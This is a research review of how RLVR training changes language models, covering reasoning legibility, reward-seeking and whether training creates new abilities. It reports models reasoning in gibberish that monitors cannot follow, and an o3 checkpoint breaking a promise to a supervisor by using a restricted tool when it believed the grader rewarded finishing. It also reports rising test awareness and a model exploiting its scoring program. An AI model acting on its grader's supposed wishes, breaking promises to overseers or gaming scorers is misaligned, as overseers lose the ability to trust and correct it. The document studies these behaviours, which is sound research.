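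Reasoning also seems to have changed in a different way in each Llama and Gemma run. Models from other RLVR runs were worse at following it than SFT models were at following one another's. This matters for monitoring, because a second model trained on the same tasks might not be able to follow the first one's reasoning.

The evidence that new tasks cause drift is suggestive, but it comes from one dataset and three models that differ in many other ways. A stronger test would be to train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The comparison with SFT may also exaggerate the effect, since the SFT models learned from clear human-written solutions and their output may have become easier to follow than it was before training.

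Wang and colleagues saw a more extreme case after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, when their model began to surround the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. Its reasoning on test problems remained readable, so readable reasoning on a benchmark doesn't guarantee readable reasoning on the problems a model trained on most.

Unreadable text may still be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a study by Jose in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance. Readers therefore can't assume that the strange passages are irrelevant or that familiar words have their usual meaning. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning should test its readability throughout training, especially on tasks that are new to the model.

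### Acting on what the grader rewards

A model can also learn reward-seeking, which means reasoning about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and doing whatever it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw to earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a blog post on a joint study for Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives an example of reward hacking in which a model always skips difficult tests out of habit, without thinking about the grader.

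If a verifier always rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer's intentions behave identically and earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't favor either. But where the verifier is wrong, reward-seeking earns more, so training should make it more common.

To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

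1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one behavior and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behavior.

If behavior follows the grader's supposed preference in both copies, the model is reward-seeking on those tasks. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, not what AI models do, so they give the model no examples of AI behavior to imitate.

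Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader's choice on coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

One test of honesty requires the model to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, even though it can't finish the work without it. The table shows how often the model broke that promise.

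| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the main effect was that the model became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is still worrying, because such honesty might not last if the model believed nobody was grading it.

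Two results support the measurement. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which authority each of three test models had been trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack also followed the grader far more than the original did, with an average difference between the two copies of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding, and can't rule out that some difference between the documents favored the grader. The trend over training also comes from a single run, and its strength varied by task.

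*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a replication done during the ARENA 9.0 course, applied the method to published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This is evidence against the idea that every RLVR run makes a model reward-seeking. It doesn't contradict the o3 result, since the two models differ in their training data, their verifiers and probably the amount of reinforcement learning. The null result could also mean that the artificial documents did not change the model's beliefs enough to affect its behavior.

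Longer RLVR may have changed how Olmo reasons about being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with Olmo 3.1, which had about three more weeks of RLVR on the same data. The later model mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be in a test. A model must think about being graded to adjust its behavior to what it believes the grader wants, but it can also notice a test without trying to please the grader.

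## Does the training create new abilities or make existing ones reliable?

RLVR raises a model's success rate on single attempts, but it may only make reliable what the model could already do occasionally. In mathematics, most evidence supports that view. In some controlled tasks, though, RLVR has taught models to combine steps they already knew into solutions that their base models practically never produced. Researchers disagree partly because they use different tests for what a base model "cannot" do. Most of the experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

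### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. The base version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was about nine points ahead of the trained version on the Minerva benchmark at 128 attempts.

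Two invented problems show how a model can improve at one attempt and get worse at 128.

| Problem | Base, 1 attempt | Trained, 1 attempt | Base, 128 attempts | Trained, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| F | 3% | 0.1% | 98% | 12% |
| Average | 6.5% | 45% | 99% | 56% |

Yue and colleagues found that after training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but the model failed more problems on every attempt. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

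Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test.

They also asked whether the trained model's solutions were ones the base model might have written. For this they used perplexity, which is low when a model finds each token of a text easy to predict:

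$$\text{PPL} = (q_1\,q_2 \cdots q_T)^{-1/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $q_t$ is the probability the model assigns to token $t$ given the problem and the earlier tokens.

Measured by perplexity, the trained model's solutions were as predictable to the base model as the more typical of the base model's own solutions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the test covered only two problems and perplexity averages over all tokens, so a few decisive ones can have little effect on it. If a 1,000-token solution contains five tokens that the base model would each choose only 1% of the time, the base model would choose all five only once in ten billion attempts, but they would raise the perplexity by just 2.3%.

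A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so the base model's coverage was not the limit of what a model of that size could learn. Yue and colleagues conclude that the RLVR methods of the time did not produce new reasoning, but leave open whether much more training would.

### Questions gained and lost in longer training

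NVIDIA's ProRL tests that possibility, and its developers argue that long training does extend what a model can solve. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL's models and several others with their base models question by question, using up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. In the table, gained questions are those that only the trained model solved, and lost questions are those that only the base model solved.

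| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 (1.5B) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7B) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14B) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

ProRL v2 solved 5.7% of the questions that its base model had missed and failed 6.8% of those that its base model had solved. Sampling luck alone would produce about equal gains and losses, so ProRL v2's losses are too large to be due to chance, although the Phi-4 model's losses could be.

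Puzzles give the best evidence that ProRL gave the model new abilities. The first ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model, even at the largest number of attempts tested, on three tasks: a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a box-moving task and coloring graphs with 20 vertices. More often, the base model caught up as the number of attempts grew. On a harder set of graph-coloring problems, the ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one attempt and the base model 12%, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

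On three other puzzles, the base model overtook ProRL with more attempts. In one that asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led 40% to 30% with 1,024.

Lucky guesses may explain some of these reversals. The base model overtook ProRL on puzzles with short answers, such as a number or a family relation, while ProRL kept its lead on puzzles with longer answers, such as a color for every vertex of a graph. Training also made the models' final answers less varied, so a trained model makes fewer different guesses, which matters when the number of attempts is very large. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 28 of 30 problems within 8,192 attempts and ProRL solved 25. With that many attempts, a model that guessed at random one time in ten would guess the right answer to more than half of the problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge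 that rare false successes can affect their counts when there are this many attempts.

A comparison with SFT used only 256 attempts, so this objection applies to it less. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with SFT and once with RLVR. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RLVR version solved 41% and the SFT version 36%. With 256 attempts, the SFT version solved 67%, the base model 63% and the RLVR version 55%.

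### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang studied how much RLVR improves results when a model gets one attempt at a problem rather than hundreds. He compared 20 released RLVR models with the models they were trained from, all of which already wrote long reasoning before answering. Each model attempted every problem eight times under a fixed token limit.

An attempt earns credit only if the model finishes within the limit and gets the answer right. Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 55% of those right, for a score of 49.5%. Under Yang's split, 16.5 points of the 19.5-point gain come from finishing more often, and 3 points come from getting a larger share of finished attempts right.

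The third part, reach, covers problems that the base model finished on all eight attempts and got wrong every time. Call this set $U$, and let $U'$ be the problems on which the trained model did the same. With $n$ problems in total,

$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{x\in U} p_{\text{trained}}(x) - \sum_{x\in U'} p_{\text{base}}(x)\right)$$

The subtraction corrects for chance, since either model can miss a problem eight times and solve it later.

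Under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing responses within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. Much of that gain disappeared when the base models were given more tokens. On problems where the trained models did better within 4,000 tokens, the base models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% with 64,000 tokens, above the trained models' 68%.

At the token limits used in training, the trained models gained an average of 2.6 points on physics from reliability, 1.7 from finishing and 0.3 from reach. No model gained more than 2.1 points from reach on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets. The small gains from reach are striking because eight failures is a low bar for saying that a model cannot solve a problem.

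Yang then examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. He gave the base models 56 more attempts at each of 121 cases, and they solved 87. In another 22, the difference disappeared when he generated new solutions, and in 9 the models' answers differed only in form. That left 3 real differences, and he found 2 more by reading the other 23 cases.

The reliability gains also seem to come from steps the base models already used. Language models compared right and wrong solutions to problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts. They identified a step that decided the outcome in 26 cases, and each step appeared in the base model's own attempts. In 17 of the 26, the base model's wrong solutions stated the step but did not carry it through.

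This is the most detailed evidence that RLVR mainly changes how models use what they know, but Yang's definition of reach excludes problems the base model never solved if it ran out of tokens in at least one of its eight attempts. Yang counted these problems under finishing or reliability, and they accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gains. Counting them as unsolved by the base model would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, though no other model's would exceed 2.

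### Supplying knowledge during training

Even if RLVR cannot discover missing knowledge, it might still teach a model to use knowledge it is given. Yang tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by supplying the "setup" of a physics problem, the choice of principles and quantities that comes before any algebra. The base model could solve at most 16 of the 160 hard training problems within eight attempts.

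Ordinary RLVR raised accuracy on held-out problems from 16% to 26%, and the gain came from finishing solutions. The table compares its accuracy on the hard held-out problems with that of each way of supplying the setup.

| Method | Difference from ordinary RLVR (points) |
|---|---|
| Hints in the prompt | +1 (95% interval −1 to +3) |
| A teacher's full derivation | −5 (−8 to −3) |
| The model writes out the setup | −3 (−5 to −1) |
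| Fine-tuning to ask questions about the setup first | No gain over the base model |
| A reward for a good setup | Could not be measured |

All five methods changed the model during training. For example, when the model had to write out the setup, the share of correct setups rose from 29% to 45%. Yang could evaluate four of the methods, and none was shown to help more than ordinary RLVR on new problems. The fifth failed because the model learned to exploit the program that scored its setups.

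The experiment is too small to rule out transfer. It used one run per method, each of at most 60 updates, and the model saw each problem about twice. Yang estimates that the test could have detected a gain a third as large as ordinary RLVR's, but could have missed a smaller one.

### Combining known skills

The case for new abilities starts from tasks in which a model knows every part but cannot combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does, then hid the definitions and trained the model with GRPO on problems that apply two functions in a row. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in the GRPO training.

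After training on compositions of only two functions, the model's accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on compositions of three and from 1% to 15% on compositions of four. The base model did poorly on these harder problems even with many attempts. A version trained with RLVR on single functions reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on compositions of two. If errors on single functions were its only weakness, it should have reached about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) on those compositions, so it evidently lacked the skill of combining functions.

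Rejection fine-tuning, which samples solutions, keeps the correct ones and uses them for SFT, did not teach that skill. When Yuan and colleagues used it on the same two-function problems, the model solved 15% of problems with two functions and at most 2.6% of those with three, compared with 64% and 27% after RLVR.

The skill also carried over to the arithmetic task Countdown. A model that had learned Countdown's basic steps and was then trained with RLVR only on strings solved 35% of Countdown problems at the third level of difficulty. In a separate study, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown itself. Those models went on to solve larger problems and to build expressions with structures they had not seen in training.

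*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues'. It uses problems that chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RLVR on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains. When the fine-tuning data contained no chains, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part separately.

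The difference most likely depends on whether the model ever succeeded during training. Yuan and colleagues began with two-function problems, which their model could sometimes solve. A model that has never practiced chains will almost never solve one with three to five parts, so it gets almost nothing to learn from. Llama had probably also seen many nested function calls in pretraining, which would have given it a start.

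Other experiments fit this explanation. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), RLVR alone stayed below 3% accuracy on compositions of four string functions. A short supervised stage with composed examples brought the model to about 40%, and RLVR then raised that to about 50% with half as much training data as the RLVR-only run. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) found the same pattern in three small language models. Some versions could perform every basic step reliably but did not improve with RLVR because they never produced a complete solution during training.

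Training a model on skills separately is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RLVR often brought models above 69% on separate mathematics skills, but the models generally still failed on problems that needed two skills. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this was because the training gave no reward for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks.

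Larger models benefit from combined problems as well. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became part of the second. On sets of three joined problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% after this training and 40% after RLVR on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78% and 58%, respectively. These are averages over single attempts, so they don't show whether the models could now solve problems they previously couldn't solve at all.

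### A task in which every step can be checked

Nobody can fully list the text Llama was pretrained on or check every line of its reasoning with a program. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Azwar Abdulsalam, Nishil Patel and Andrew Saxe avoided both problems by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language.

The language has 20 symbols and a set of rules for replacing a string with a single symbol. For example, one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a". The model first learned from random sequences of rule applications, in both directions. In the RLVR stage, it had to reduce a long string to one target symbol. The verifier checked the format and the final symbol but not whether each step obeyed the rules.

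The model had only 256 tokens for each solution. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution that uses one rule at a time fits within that limit. Each further level adds one step, so such solutions are too long at difficulties 2 to 5. The next table shows how often the base model solved these problems.

| Attempts | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
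| 64 | 50% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 50% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 63% | 19% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

After RLVR, the model solved problems even at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts by using valid shortcuts it had learned. Most of these combined several consecutive rules into one step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". Others applied two independent rules at once. Shortcuts of the first kind became common after about 5,000 training steps, and by about training step 12,500 they outnumbered ordinary solution steps. By the end of training, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

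Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then leveled off. It also produced shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. GRPO's use of failures helps to explain the difference. Suppose that $n$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, and that a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. The advantages of the rollouts containing that step then add up to

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

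If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successful rollouts and five of six failed ones, the advantages of the rollouts containing it sum to −1.15, so GRPO makes the shortcut less probable. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successful rollout, including its invalid step.

The model learned the shortcuts when its pretraining data contained many reductions in a row. It learned far fewer shortcuts when the data contained about as many reductions overall but fewer in a row. RLVR therefore built on partial procedures that were already present.

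Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught the model to remove one gate at a time. Some circuits were too large to simplify this way within the token limit, and on these the model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After RLVR, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts. Every success used at least one valid shortcut.

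One of these shortcuts simplifies "X or (Y xor Y)" to X, which is valid because "Y xor Y" is always false. The model was never shown this shortcut or required to use it during training, yet it applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits, so it probably had not just memorized strings that earned rewards.

### How many failed attempts mean "cannot"?

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a base model can solve any problem, since even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether a model counts as unable to solve a problem therefore depends on the number of attempts.

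Whether RLVR appears to create a new ability or make an existing one more reliable can depend on how many attempts the base model gets. Suppose training raises a success rate from one in 100,000 to one in two. The base model would have a 99% chance of failing all of 1,024 attempts, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a million. At difficulties 4 and 5, the base model had no successes on 32 problems with 1,024 attempts each, so its average success rate could still be as high as about one in 11,000, at 95% confidence.

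Qu proposes tying the limit to the number of attempts that are feasible in training. This is useful in practice because it indicates whether RLVR is likely to find anything to reward. Qu also summarizes a 2025 theory paper whose coverage principle supports the same focus. In that paper, "coverage" means the probability that a pretrained model gives to good responses, rather than the set of problems it solves. The paper shows that this probability matters for later training and repeated sampling in a way that the model's average prediction error does not fully capture.

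A base model can limit RLVR without limiting it permanently, because training on shorter problems can make longer solutions probable enough to find. Yuan and colleagues' model seems to have improved on longer compositions this way.

### Familiar subjects leave little room for new solutions

Yuan and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks hide new abilities because the base model can already solve most of the problems with enough attempts. They call this the "reranking illusion". Results from ProRL partly support them. ProRL v2 solved 48 questions that its base model had missed, and 39 of these were outside mathematics, where the base model had left many more unsolved. But ProRL v2 solved similar shares of the missed questions in both groups, about 7% in mathematics and 6% elsewhere. The larger number of gains outside mathematics therefore reflects the larger number of unsolved questions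 more than a difference in how well RLVR worked. Forgetting can also hide gains, because an average over all problems subtracts the losses from the gains.

*MATH-Beyond* (2025) is a benchmark of mathematics problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters failed even with 1,024 attempts, so it leaves more room for improvement. The ProRL model and DeepScaleR, another RLVR model, both did poorly on it with the same number of attempts. This is good evidence that a lack of hard problems doesn't explain all of the negative results. Choosing problems that other models failed should, if anything, favor a model that wasn't used in the selection.

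However, the problems may have been too hard. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with synthetic arithmetic suggest that RLVR extends coverage mainly to problems just beyond what the model learned in pretraining. A benchmark of problems that no small model can solve may contain few of these.

The stage at which RLVR starts could matter too. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues, who applied RLVR directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and found gains at both small and large numbers of attempts. When they used SFT first, RLVR mostly made outputs less varied. Many released models, including all 20 in Yang's comparison, started from a model that had already learned to write long reasoning.

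### Token limits can make a shortcut look like a new ability

In Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial language, the base model failed on the harder levels partly because the ordinary solution did not fit within 256 tokens. With a higher token limit, it could presumably have solved more of those problems using the ordinary solution. Much of the gain from training would probably count as finishing under Yang's definitions, but Abdulsalam and colleagues count it as a new strategy.

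Both descriptions can be right, because a model can save tokens in different ways. In Yang's 8-billion-parameter run, the model learned to hesitate less. RLVR halved the number of words such as "wait" and "actually", and accuracy did not change on problems that the model finished both before and after training. The model in the artificial language instead learned operations that did not appear as single steps in its training data. The token limit was also not the only obstacle there, since the base model still failed to solve more than a third of the problems at difficulty 1 after 1,024 attempts, even though the ordinary solution fits within the limit at that difficulty.

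### Is a new combination a new ability?

It seems too strict to call an ability new only if it uses nothing from earlier training. A mathematical proof combines known steps, and finding the right combination is usually the hard part. None of these experiments shows an ability that is new by that strict standard. Yuan and colleagues taught their model every function in advance, and Abdulsalam and colleagues describe RLVR as building procedures from ingredients that the base model supplies.

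A more useful standard is whether the model can apply the combination to cases that training did not cover. By that standard, the string functions and the logic circuits both count as new abilities. But these gains seem not to extend to problems that need a new kind of strategy. In *OMEGA*, models scored close to zero on most such problems. Similarly, Sun and colleagues had models write programs to simulate moving objects. After RLVR, 60% to 70% of the programs were fully correct on unseen combinations of familiar features, but almost none were correct on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

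Qu's framework uses this distinction to predict the effect of RLVR. If a model already produces complete solutions occasionally, RLVR should make them more reliable. If it has the parts but almost never combines them, RLVR can teach it to do so, provided easier problems or examples first produce some successes. If it lacks some of the parts, it needs other training first. The framework explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies, because the mathematics studies mostly tested models in the first situation and the synthetic-task studies created the second. It is harder to apply to ordinary mathematics, where researchers do not agree on what the parts are.

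### What larger models might change

The experiments that isolate the effect of RLVR are small compared with the training of frontier models, and trends within them don't clearly show what would happen at that scale. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the 14-billion-parameter models lost fewer questions than ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model but also gained fewer. In Yang's comparison, four of the five models with 7 billion parameters or more had higher reach than any smaller model. Most of the 32-billion-parameter model's reach disappeared when a more lenient grader accepted answers in other forms.

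Frontier models solved famous open problems in late 2026, so they can produce solutions that were not in their training data. Their developers have not published their training methods, so it is unclear how much RLVR contributed to the proofs. Pretraining, other stages of training or the amount of computation spent searching for a solution could have contributed as much.
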